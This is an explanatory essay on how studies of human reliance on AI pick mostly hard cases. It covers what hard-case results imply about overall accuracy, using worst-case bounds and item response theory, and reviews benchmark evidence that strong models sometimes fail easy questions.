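# Evaluating AI decision-makers on hard cases only, and the missing evidence about routine competence

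## Why studies show people only the hard decisions

Much of what researchers know about how people judge AI decision-makers comes from one kind of experiment, in which a participant looks at a case, sees what the AI system decided, and then accepts the decision, overrules it or rates the system. Researchers often choose difficult or disputed cases and leave out the routine ones. They have good reasons for this, but it limits what participants can learn about the system, and therefore what anyone can conclude from their judgments.

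Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave each of 100 university students ten visual puzzles from RAVEN. In each puzzle, the solver works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing panel from eight options. Twenty students worked alone. The other eighty saw an AI system's answer to each puzzle, and most also saw a written explanation, a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the model, or the probability the model assigned to each option. Students working alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and the groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%.

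Cohen and colleagues chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on exactly six out of ten in every group with AI help. They ran the models on a pool of candidate puzzles, checked the answers, and then picked ten puzzles for each group to get that score, without altering any of the AI's answers.

The heatmap group and the probability group worked only with DCNet, a neural network trained on RAVEN puzzles. DCNet scores 87.9% on the RAVEN test data, but it solved only six of the ten puzzles these students saw. Even a student who knew every right answer and kept a tally would have estimated its accuracy at 60%, which is 28 points too low for the test data, and nothing in the ten puzzles could have shown her the error. The students also rated their trust in the system from one to five, averaging 3.67 in the heatmap group and 4.54 in the probability group. It is hard to read either figure as a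 judgement of DCNet on puzzles of ordinary difficulty, since neither group had seen a normal run of them.

### Hard, contested, critical and routine cases

People often call decisions "difficult" without distinguishing between hard, contested and critical cases. A hard case is one that competent decision-makers often get wrong. A contested case is one where informed people disagree about the right decision, and often there is no agreed answer to check against. A critical case is one where the choice of action greatly affects the outcome, whether or not the choice is hard to make. A routine case is an ordinary one that competent decision-makers nearly always get right.

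Suppose a researcher picks cases from one day in a hospital emergency department. If she picks by difficulty, she gets the hairline wrist fracture that good radiologists often miss on the first X-ray. The case is neither contested nor critical, because a second scan will settle who was right and the patient wears a splint in the meantime either way. If she picks by disagreement, she gets the man with a mild infection whom half the doctors would keep overnight and half would send home. He will very likely do fine either way, and no later test will show which half was right. If she picks by stakes, she gets the cardiac arrest, where a delay can kill but every trained person on the ward knows what to do, so the case is both critical and routine. None of these criteria selects the day's forty sprains and sore throats.

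*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments in this field, similarly treats a task's risk and its subjectivity as separate dimensions. One of its examples of a subjective decision is whether a text is toxic. Accuracy is a poor measure there because readers disagree on the correct answer.

A case can also be hard for people and easy for an AI, or the reverse. Cohen and colleagues took some of their candidate puzzles from an earlier study in which most participants had got them wrong, then filtered the candidates by the AI's answers. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) graded cases by the AI's confidence, a rough measure of difficulty for the AI.

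The case mix is the proportion of hard and routine cases, either in the set that participants see or in the decision-maker's actual work. Routine competence is how reliably a decision-maker handles routine cases. Overall accuracy is the share of its decisions that are correct across the actual case mix, so it depends mostly on routine competence when most cases are routine.

### What researchers gain by leaving routine cases out

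Cohen and colleagues explain in an appendix that they wanted puzzles hard enough to give students a real reason to look at the AI's answer, and that they wanted to avoid ceiling effects. A ceiling effect occurs when nearly everyone scores close to 100%, so no treatment has room to show an advantage. If unaided students solve 97 puzzles in 100, even a perfect explanation can add only three points, and an experiment with twenty students per group would probably miss a difference that small.

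Researchers apply the same reasoning earlier, when they choose a task. Lai and colleagues observe that researchers don't favour tasks people already do well, such as telling whether an image contains a person, because people have little to gain from help. Most of the studies they surveyed use tasks whose answers don't depend on human judgement, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. People can be very poor at these tasks, and in some studies of deceptive hotel reviews, participants did little better than guess. The choice of task may therefore remove much of the easy work before anyone picks the cases. Lai and colleagues also warn that a task people find harder may increase their reliance on the AI from the start, so the results may not carry over to settings where people outperform it.

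Researchers who want to know what people do when the AI is wrong also face the problem that a good system makes too few errors for a short experiment. At DCNet's test accuracy, a student would need about 33 randomly drawn puzzles to see four errors. Cohen and colleagues showed students four errors in ten puzzles. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) also over-sampled cases that their AI got wrong, to see whether participants would follow its mistakes. They chose this over training a worse model because, they reasoned, a worse model's errors and explanations would not be realistic for a decision aid that anyone would accept.

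The field's measures also favor hard decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. Ten of them define reliance in relation to the participant's own first answer. One measure is how often people who began wrong switch to a correct AI answer, and another is how often people who began right reject a wrong one. Neither measure counts cases where the person and the AI both start with the right answer. Most routine cases will be like this, so they add almost nothing to the results of an experiment that uses these measures.

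Participants also have limited time. In a separate first study, Cohen and colleagues had 27 master's students solve up to 16 puzzles in two blocks, and ended a block once a student's first answer had differed from the AI's four times. This rule gave the researchers enough disagreements to analyse and spared the students some fatigue.

### How far the practice goes

Cohen and colleagues used the same method with logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They chose ten relatively challenging questions after checking how ChatGPT-5, OpenAI's chatbot, answered them, so that six of the AI's answers were again correct and four were wrong. Eighty students took part.

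Six years earlier, Rastogi and colleagues had gone further and changed the AI's answers. Their 47 online workers predicted whether a student would pass or fail a class, with help from a simple statistical model. In a training round of 15 cases, the model was right 85% of the time, as the workers had been told to expect. In the 36 test cases that followed, only 21 of the answers shown (58.3%) were right. The researchers had created eight of the errors by showing the opposite answer in cases of medium difficulty for the AI, all of which the model had got right.

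Without the eight flips, the model would have been right on 29 of the 36 cases, about 81%, whereas its accuracy on the test data was 66.5%. So the choice of cases made the model look more accurate than it was, and the flips then made it look less accurate than it was. The workers also saw the AI fail on cases it handles correctly, which is the sort of unrealistic error that Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

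It is hard to say how many studies select their cases in these ways, because reviewers have paid more attention to the choice of task. In *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023) reviewed 127 articles from January 2019 to August 2022 and found little evidence that researchers had considered or controlled task complexity. Some researchers justified their choice of task only by the supply of datasets or its use in earlier studies. Salimzadeh and colleagues score complexity by features such as how many pieces of information and steps a task requires, so an easy case and a hard one from the same task will usually score about the same. Raees and Papangelis still found, in literature up to 2025, that studies often ignored task difficulty. Seven of the 22 studies they reviewed used a simulated AI, which lets researchers set the error rate themselves.

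Some studies don't limit participants to hard cases. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) describes experiments with 50 cases from each of three datasets, of which each participant saw 40. The researchers chose the 50 cases to keep the AI's accuracy representative, at 88% on census records, 76% on credit applications and 82% on student results. Still, each of the two possible answers was correct on half the trials, which may not match the real proportions. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), the researchers fixed a mock AI's accuracy at 90% and told participants that figure. The drawback is that each participant saw only 30 cases, so they had about three AI errors to respond to.

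### When the selection stops being sound

Selecting cases where the AI errs is the right design for studying how people respond to errors. In the LSAT study, students who saw a wrong answer from ChatGPT-5 along with its written explanation rejected the answer and found the right one 47.5% of the time, against 27.5% for students who saw the answer alone. That comparison is useful even without knowing how often ChatGPT-5 errs on the LSAT overall. Safety testing can work on the same principle. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a method that examines how people perform alongside strong, mediocre and poor AI performance, and reports that human experts often struggle to recognise AI mistakes and recover from them. Waiting for such mistakes to occur at their natural rate might take testers a long time.

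People may, however, treat an error differently when errors are common. Rastogi and colleagues limited the number of errors they planted because participants who see too many apparent mistakes may lose trust in the AI. A recovery rate measured on a set where the AI fails four times in ten may therefore not hold for a system that fails once in ten, because people have less reason to stay alert.

Averaging over the whole set creates a larger problem, because which form of help looks better depends on the mix of cases the researchers chose. In the puzzle study, students who saw probabilities agreed with 75.8% of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 37.5% of its wrong ones. Students who saw written explanations agreed with 84.2% and recovered from 16.2%. With six correct AI answers and four wrong ones, the probabilities score higher overall, 60.5% to 57.0%. If the AI were right nine times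 in ten and these rates stayed the same, the explanations would score higher, 77.4% to 72.0%. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and different models supplied the answers, so these results are not a sound basis for choosing an interface.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can blame poor performance on human bias only if they gave participants the information that a perfectly rational person would need to find the best decision. That information includes how the AI's answers relate to the correct answers in the study's cases, and participants who don't know how the researchers picked the cases may lack it. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions that Hullman and colleagues examined, 39 drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions, and only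 ten of those 39 met this standard in at least one condition.

In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, workers had heard that the model was 85% accurate and had watched it perform at that level. A rational person with that background would rely on the model in the test round and do worse as a result. The researchers intended this, because they wanted to induce excessive reliance, and they point out that a real system can also do worse on new data than on old. Their main finding was that workers disagreed with 48% of the planted errors when they had ten seconds per case and 67% when they had 25. That finding holds even though the workers had good reason to rely on the model, because every worker went through all the time limits after the same training. The experiment would give much weaker support to a claim that the workers trusted the model more than they had reason to.

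Telling participants how accurate an AI is helps, but less than one might hope. In the first study by Cohen and colleagues, which had 27 students, the screen gave the AI's historical accuracy as about 76%. The researchers meant this as a rough summary of DCNet's 87.9% accuracy on the test data and the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, which had solved ten of 16 puzzles. Each student worked with one model in one block and the other model in the other, so the figure matched neither model's accuracy. The puzzles in this study also tended to be difficult. A student who saw the AI make mistakes couldn't tell whether 76% was too high or the puzzles were unusually hard unless she knew how the researchers had picked them.

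## What hard cases alone imply about overall accuracy

Suppose the researchers tell a participant that every case in the study was hard, that hard cases make up 5% of the system's real work, and that the system gets 60% of them right. She still can't calculate the system's overall accuracy, but she can calculate its lowest and highest possible values.

### The lowest and highest possible accuracy

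Write h for the share of real cases that are hard, a for the system's accuracy on them, and r for its accuracy on the rest. To keep things simple, treat every case that isn't hard as routine. Then:

overall accuracy = h·a + (1 − h)·r

The study measures a, the AI's accuracy on hard cases. The share of cases that are hard, h, must come from another source, such as a hospital's records of the patients it sees. The study provides no evidence about r, the AI's accuracy on routine cases, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Overall accuracy therefore lies between h·a and h·a + (1 − h). If h is 5% and a is 60%, the hard cases contribute 3 percentage points and the routine cases contribute anything from 0 to 95, so overall accuracy is between 3% and 98%. The arithmetic is the same whether "hard" means hard for people or hard for the AI.

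Survey researchers face the same problem when some people don't answer. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) splits a population into people who answered and people who didn't, and lets the missing answers take any possible value. The resulting range is exactly as wide as the share of missing answers, which is 95% in the example.

Showing the participant more hard cases would not narrow the range. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain even in an infinitely large sample of the same kind. Using 20,000 hard cases instead of 20 would give a much more precise estimate of accuracy on those cases, but the range for overall accuracy would still be 95 points wide. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the mathematics of such ranges, calls them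 "worst case" bounds because they are the widest range that fits the data.

How much hard-case accuracy narrows the range of possible overall accuracy depends heavily on the case mix. If 90% of a specialist clinic's cases are hard, the same 60% accuracy on hard cases puts overall accuracy between 54% and 64%, and a study of hard cases alone gives the clinic most of the information it needs. If the participant doesn't know h, the share of cases that are hard, overall accuracy could be almost anything. She can't estimate h from a study that shows only hard cases, because the researchers set the share of hard cases in the study themselves.

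Manski would rather report a wide range, such as 3% to 98%, and then narrow it with assumptions that people can defend. He warns that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger, a principle he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Such a range may still seem too wide to be worth reporting. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for missing survey data in 1953 but abandoned them because they often gave very conservative results.

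The mild assumption that the system does at least as well on routine cases as on hard ones raises the lower bound from 3% to 60% and leaves the upper bound at 98%. The much stronger assumption that it does equally well on both gives a single figure of 60%. Anyone who reads the study's 60% as the system's general accuracy is making the stronger assumption, usually without noticing, which is called selection neglect. Statisticians call the general form of this assumption "missing at random", and Manski thinks it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is especially hard to defend when researchers left out the routine cases because they were easy.

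If r is close to 100%, overall accuracy is close to 98%. But inferring such a high r from the fact that the cases are routine assumes that the system is competent. We have independent evidence of an experienced radiologist's competence, including her training and years of work that colleagues have checked, but a new AI system's competence may be what the study was meant to establish.

### Three systems that a hard-only study would misjudge

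The following three systems all face a case mix with 5% hard cases.

| System | Accuracy on hard cases | Accuracy on routine cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| B | 60% | 90% | 88.5% |
| C | 70% | 90% | 89.0% |

In a study of hard cases alone, C would rank first, and A and B would tie for second. Over 1,000 real cases, though, A makes about 21 errors, B makes 115 and C makes 110, so C makes about five times as many errors as A.

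With this case mix, a percentage point of accuracy on routine cases counts 19 times as much as a point on hard cases. C's ten-point lead over B on hard cases adds only half a point to its overall accuracy, while A's 9.9-point lead over B on routine cases adds 9.4 points.

C would sometimes be the better choice. It has higher overall accuracy than A if hard cases make up at least half of the work. Even with only 5% hard cases, it does less total harm than A if an error on a hard case does at least 19 times as much damage as an error on a routine one. Errors on hard cases could be that damaging in some jobs, but difficulty alone doesn't make them so. In the emergency department described earlier, an error on the routine cardiac arrest would do far more damage than one on the hard wrist fracture.

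### How much each case reveals

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If the ratio is 3, someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now favour the first by 3 to 1. The ratios of independent observations multiply.

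Suppose the participant wants to know whether she is dealing with A or B. Both systems get 60% of hard cases right, so the likelihood ratio is 60/60 for a correct decision and 40/40 for an incorrect one. Both ratios equal 1, and multiplying them over a thousand hard cases still gives 1, so she would have no more reason to favour A than when she started.

Routine cases do help her. Each correct decision on a routine case is about 1.11 times as likely from A as from B (99.9/90). That is weak evidence, but 20 correct decisions in a row favour A by about 8 to 1. A single error is much stronger evidence, favouring B by 100 to 1, because B gets one routine case in ten wrong and A one in a thousand. She would need about 44 correct routine decisions in a row to cancel it out.

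To tell B from C, however, she needs hard cases, because the two systems have the same accuracy on routine ones. A score of 70 out of 100 on hard cases is about nine times as likely from a system with 70% accuracy on such cases as from one with 60%. Hard cases are therefore good evidence about accuracy on hard cases, and researchers who want to know only that have no reason to add other cases.

These ratios also depend on how far apart the hypotheses are. If the question were whether a system gets 99% or 98% of routine cases right, 20 correct decisions would favour 99% by only about 1.2 to 1, and an error would favour 98% by 2 to 1. A few routine cases therefore can't settle every question about routine competence.

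### Why a hard test might be enough

This section has so far assumed that a system's accuracy on hard cases is unrelated to its accuracy on routine ones. People usually expect the two to be related. Universities don't test calculus students on adding fractions, because a student who can solve most of the difficult problems in a calculus exam can almost certainly add fractions. If AI systems are like such students, a system that does well on hard cases will do even better on routine ones, and an evaluation loses very little by leaving the routine cases out.

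Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many standardised tests, makes this idea precise. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question, or item, a difficulty, and places both on the same scale. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, about 2.7. This is a single-ability model because one number per test-taker determines the chance of success on every item.

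In the Rasch model, the natural logarithm of a system's odds of success on an item equals the system's ability minus the item's difficulty. Suppose a system gets 60% of items of difficulty 2 right. Its odds of success are 1.5, and the logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.4, so its ability is about 2.4. On items of difficulty −2, its ability exceeds the difficulty by 4.4, which gives a success rate of about 99%. If these easy items represent the system's routine cases and 5% of its work is hard, its overall accuracy is about 97%. Without the model, the 60% result would show only that overall accuracy is between 3% and 98%.

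The model also gives a narrow estimate of accuracy on easy items from a small study of hard ones. With 100 hard items, the statistical margin of error on the system's ability is about ±0.4. That puts its accuracy on the easy items between about 98.2% and 99.2%, although nobody has tested the system on any of them.

Economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe the assumptions behind this kind of reasoning in a more general form. In their Ability Model, success becomes no less likely as ability rises and no more likely as difficulty rises. A third condition is that as tasks get harder, a stronger agent's success rate falls proportionally less than a weaker agent's. Success on a hard task is therefore better evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task is better evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one.

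The formula above satisfies these conditions, so it can show how large the differences are. A correct answer to an item of difficulty 2 favours the system with an ability of 2.4 over a weaker one with an ability of 0 by 5 to 1, while a correct answer to an item of difficulty −2 favours it by only 1.1 to 1. A wrong answer to the hard item favours the weaker system by 2.2 to 1, and a wrong answer to the easy item favours it by about 10 to 1.

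Testers leave easy items out, even though failing one is such strong evidence, because a strong system would hardly ever fail one. The system in the example gets about one in 80 of the easy items wrong, and the other 79 answers provide very little information. Testers therefore compare items by Fisher information, which measures how much an item contributes on average to the precision of the ability estimate. In this model, it equals P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer, and it is highest when P is 50%. For the system in the example, it is 0.24 for a hard item and 0.012 for an easy one, so one hard item contributes about as much as 20 easy ones.

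Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, built a test for language models on this principle. Their formula also gives each item a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. They estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 language models. Like the adaptive exams some schools use, the test estimates a model's ability, picks the item with the highest Fisher information at that ability, updates the estimate with the result, and repeats. When they simulated a model improving during training, the most informative items shifted from very easy to very difficult.

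On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, the adaptive test gave steadier results than a random sample of items and better predicted how models would rank on a related test, with one-fiftieth as many items. Hofmann and colleagues also compared it with an earlier method for picking ten items per test. The average error in predicting a model's rank on a related test was 20 places with the earlier method and ten with the adaptive test.

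However, hard items are efficient only for strong candidates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor, GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. OpenAI's much later models o1 and o3 would probably both do so well on WinoGrande, an easier test of commonsense reasoning, that the test couldn't distinguish between them. A researcher choosing between several strong systems therefore has good reason to use hard cases, provided that one ability governs success on all of them.

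### The assumption behind the inference

The single-ability model can reach 99% without testing a routine case because it rules out the situation in the table. If hard cases are equally difficult for A and B, and both systems get the same share right, the model gives them the same ability and therefore the same accuracy on routine cases, so the gap between 99.9% and 90% can't exist. The model also rules out C, because a system that beats A on hard cases would have to do at least as well as A on routine ones. Results from hard cases alone can't test the model's assumption that such systems don't occur.

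Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that the Ability Model implies agents keep the same ranking across all tasks, which may be false if different agents are good at different kinds of task. They say it is largely an open question whether AI systems have a consistent ranking.

A small change to the formula again allows a system very like B. Imagine a system that fails 10% of cases for reasons unrelated to difficulty, perhaps because it sometimes misreads the format of a document. Its success rate is then 0.9 times the rate that the formula gives. With an ability of about 2.7, it gets 60% of the hard items right, the same as the system with an ability of 2.4 and no such fault. But it gets only 89% of the easy items right, while the other system gets 99%. If all the hard items are equally difficult, a researcher could not tell the two systems apart by testing them on hard items alone, however many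 were used.

METR, a research organisation, has had to deal with the same problem in fitting these curves to real AI systems. It measures systems by the length of task they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its curve has the same shape as the formula above, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) observed that language models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, although the curve predicts almost certain success on them. One alternative it tried was a "reliability ceiling", which multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995. METR based this figure on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time.

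METR's usual curve also differs from the single-ability model by giving each AI system its own slope, which sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Two systems that each complete half of all four-hour tasks would score the same in a study that used only those tasks, even if their slopes differed. If the first has a slope of 1, it completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 99% of tasks that take a person about two and a half minutes. If the second has a slope of 0.5, it completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person a second and a half.

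Researchers could estimate the slope from hard tasks of several lengths, but they would then have to extend the curve to easy tasks that nobody had tested. An analysis by METR gives some idea of how risky this is. METR altered the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the task length at which the curve predicted 50% success fell from 12 hours to nine. The length for 80% success almost doubled, to over two hours. Both estimates changed because the perfect record on short tasks allowed a much steeper curve. If results on short tasks can change the estimate for long ones this much, a curve fitted only to long tasks is a poor guide to short ones.

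METR found some support for a simpler model that gives every AI system's curve the same slope. When METR left out a group of similar tasks and predicted the results on them, this model did best. METR interprets this to mean that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each system outweighs the benefit. That is a good reason to use a common slope when there are only about 230 tasks, but it doesn't show that every system's true slope is the same.

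Routine competence also requires very high success rates, where these curves are least reliable. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) said that estimating the length of task that a system completes 99% of the time would require a much larger and better set of tasks, with about 300 highly diverse ones at each length. It added that, because its curve has only two parameters, better results on very hard tasks can lower the estimated length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. When a system improves on the hardest tasks, someone who extends its curve to easier ones could therefore conclude that it has become less reliable on them.

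The inference also needs accurate estimates of how difficult each case is for the system under test. Dreyfuss and Raux allow a task's difficulty to differ between people and AI systems, so a researcher who ranks cases by how often people get them wrong may be using the wrong scale. She could instead estimate difficulty from the results of other AI systems, but there are far fewer AI systems than people who sit exams. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), difficulties estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those estimated from large human samples.

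The difficulty of hard items is especially hard to estimate, because few systems do well on them. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests in their data for this reason. Overestimating difficulty makes a system look more capable than it is. If the hard items in the earlier example really had a difficulty of 1, a system that got 60% of them right would get about 97% of the easy items right, with an error rate nearly three times what the researcher had calculated.

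Despite these problems, researchers regularly use single-ability models. Ho and colleagues fitted one to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 tests, and the research group Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks AI progress. They acknowledge that a single number can't cleanly capture what an AI model can do, and say they chose one mainly for simplicity. Hofmann and colleagues assumed a single ability within each test but not across tests, because a single scale for all six tests gave worse results.

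A rough approximation can be good enough for comparing models released years apart, where it may not matter much if the scale is wrong about how a particular model handles easy questions. It matters much more when someone has to choose between A and B, because they differ only in the cases the study left out. An adaptive test is unlikely to expose the problem. As *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains, these tests skip items that a system would almost certainly get right, so a strong system will face few of the cases where an unexpected failure could show that the scale is wrong.

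Only results on routine cases can show whether the assumption holds for a given system. The theory also can't predict what people will conclude when they see only hard cases. Some participants may reason in line with the single-ability model and expect near-perfect routine work from a system that gets 60% of hard cases right. Others may take 60% as the system's overall accuracy, or decide that they can't tell.

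Researchers can also use item response theory to study these beliefs, but they need different data. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, the workers estimated how many questions another person or an AI system had got right. Kelly and colleagues then fitted their model to these estimates to infer how able the workers believed the other person or the AI to be. This perceived ability can be very different from the real ability, and a third of the workers never saw the other's actual scores.

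## Whether AI systems that pass hard tests also handle easy ones

Researchers can check the single-ability model by giving the same AI systems both hard and easy questions. If one ability governs success on all of them, a system that does well on the hard questions should make very few mistakes on the easy ones. In such tests, AI systems tend to get more right as questions get easier, but some strong systems fail simple questions that they should get right if the model were correct.

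### Success falls as tasks get harder

METR's measurements show that AI systems tend to succeed more often on tasks that take people less time. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, and 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours. If the true figures were exactly 16 and three hours, METR's usual curve would predict 99% success only on tasks of about four minutes or less. But the curve is a poor guide to Mythos's actual performance at such high success rates.

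Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found a similar trend. They tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4, and the models got fewer questions right as the questions became harder for people. The tasks were adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming cities, answering science questions and reformatting information. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty for people from features such as the number of letters in an anagram, and calibrated the estimates to people's own expectations of failure.

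A more direct test compares two versions of the same problem. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 732 fairly easy problems in mathematics, programming and instruction-following with a harder version. One easy problem is to find the number of bedrooms in two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder version is to find the number of windows in those bedrooms if each has two, so anyone who can solve it has every skill the easy version needs.

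Yang and colleagues then calculated a consistency score, the chance that a model solves the easy version of a problem given that it has solved the hard one. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 92.2%. All 19 models had consistency scores above their overall accuracy on easy problems, so a model that had solved a hard problem was more likely to solve the easy version. The difference was sometimes small, as in programming, where GPT-4 Turbo's consistency score was 88.1% and its overall accuracy on easy problems was 85.5%.

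A consistency score below 100% doesn't refute the single-ability model, which allows for some failures at every level. If a system solves every hard problem 80% of the time and every easy one 90% of the time, its consistency score is 90%, even though it is more likely to solve the easy version in every pair. Pairs in which a system does worse on the easy version over many attempts would contradict the model. Yang and colleagues describe cases where GPT-4 solved the harder problem and failed the easier one, and they attribute such failures to irrelevant details in the question and to misreadings. Their benchmark for people, a score of 100% apart from careless slips, is theoretical.

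### Simple questions that strong models got wrong

Zhou and colleagues also looked for a level of difficulty below which models made no errors, and found almost none. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on science questions of low to medium difficulty, but on the other tasks its gains over GPT-3.5 were mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones. Their example of what users run into is models that can add numbers with 50 or more digits but fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92".

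These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the study left out models that use more sophisticated reasoning techniques or outside tools. Zhou and colleagues also compiled dozens of unreliable answers from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but we can't tell from a list of failures how often they happen.

Some apparent errors on easy questions come from faults in the questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, therefore cleaned samples from 15 older tests that many developers considered solved. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong official answers and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, such as one that begins with ten cow stalls and ends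 with twenty.

The cleaning cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The remaining errors were real mistakes by the models. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

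The strongest model in the study nevertheless did very well. OpenAI's o1, on its highest reasoning setting, made 13 errors on 2,752 text questions and none at all on ten of the 14 text-based sets. The weakest, Mistral Small, made 275. Vendrow and colleagues conclude that more capable models are generally also more reliable, as the single-ability model predicts. The ranking of models depended on the type of question, however, as these error counts show:

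| Model | High-school mathematics (268 questions) | One reading-comprehension set (164) | Working out what a pronoun refers to (195) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (high) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| o3-mini (high) | 2 | 35 | 14 |

Someone who chose between o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by their mathematics results would have picked o3-mini, which made more than ten times as many errors on the reading questions. Vendrow and colleagues report that o3-mini scored 79.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored about the same, 79%, on the reading questions, which are much easier for people.

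A separate ability for each subject would explain these reversals, but not failures that depend on how a question is worded. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time, sometimes after working out the order correctly. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a different fault. It sometimes rounded up when the answer to a division problem was already a whole number, making its answer one too high. It did this on 20% of problems whose answer was a prime number, and much less often when the answer had many divisors. A model's score on harder questions would not reveal either fault.

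### Newer models and AI agents

*Verus-SpecGym*, a test from May 2026, includes both hard and easy problems and was run on much newer models. It covers a specialised task, turning a programming problem into a precise formal statement of what a correct solution must do. The problems have difficulty ratings from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests for people. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 50% of problems rated 2400 to 2700, 62% of those rated 1800 to 2100, and 90% of the easiest, rated 600 to 900.

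A curve fitted to only the two harder groups and extended to the easiest one would have predicted about 81%, or roughly twice as many errors as the model made. Any such curve is uncertain because the hardest group contains few problems. Even so, the model did better on easy problems than its results on hard ones suggested, and for another system or task the prediction could have been too high.

The 10% failure rate on the easiest problems is also ambiguous, because the ratings measure how hard a problem is to solve, while the task was to specify it. *Verus-SpecGym* suggests that even simple problems can have input limits or special cases that are hard to write down completely. Some of these "easy" problems may therefore be hard for a competent person to specify.

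In a test from October 2026, reported in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a system from TypeSafe AI that chooses between options and returns a probability for each. In a classic probability problem, one statement gives a person's occupation, and the other adds that the person belongs to an activist group. The first must be at least as likely as the second. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original problem and wrongly in all 500 responses to an adapted version, with an average confidence of about 95% in the wrong answers.

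People often get this problem wrong too, so it isn't a routine case. But both versions depend on the same rule, and the single-ability model could explain the difference only by treating the adapted version as much harder. When Imperatrice and colleagues extended the test to 30 problems of this type, Jev broke the rule in 54% of 15,000 responses. A study that used only one of the first two versions would have reported either perfect or hopeless performance, and collecting thousands more answers to that version would not have helped.

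Some recent results are less uneven. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect accuracy on structured multiple-choice questions, with errors concentrated in questions that need probability calculations or involve changing scientific knowledge. Different models gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. This pattern is close to what a single-ability model predicts, although the study warns against treating the scores as evidence of clinical reliability.

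Many newer systems are agents, which carry out a task over several steps instead of answering one question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and GAIA, a set of open-ended problems that often require browsing the web. They ran each task several times because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt.

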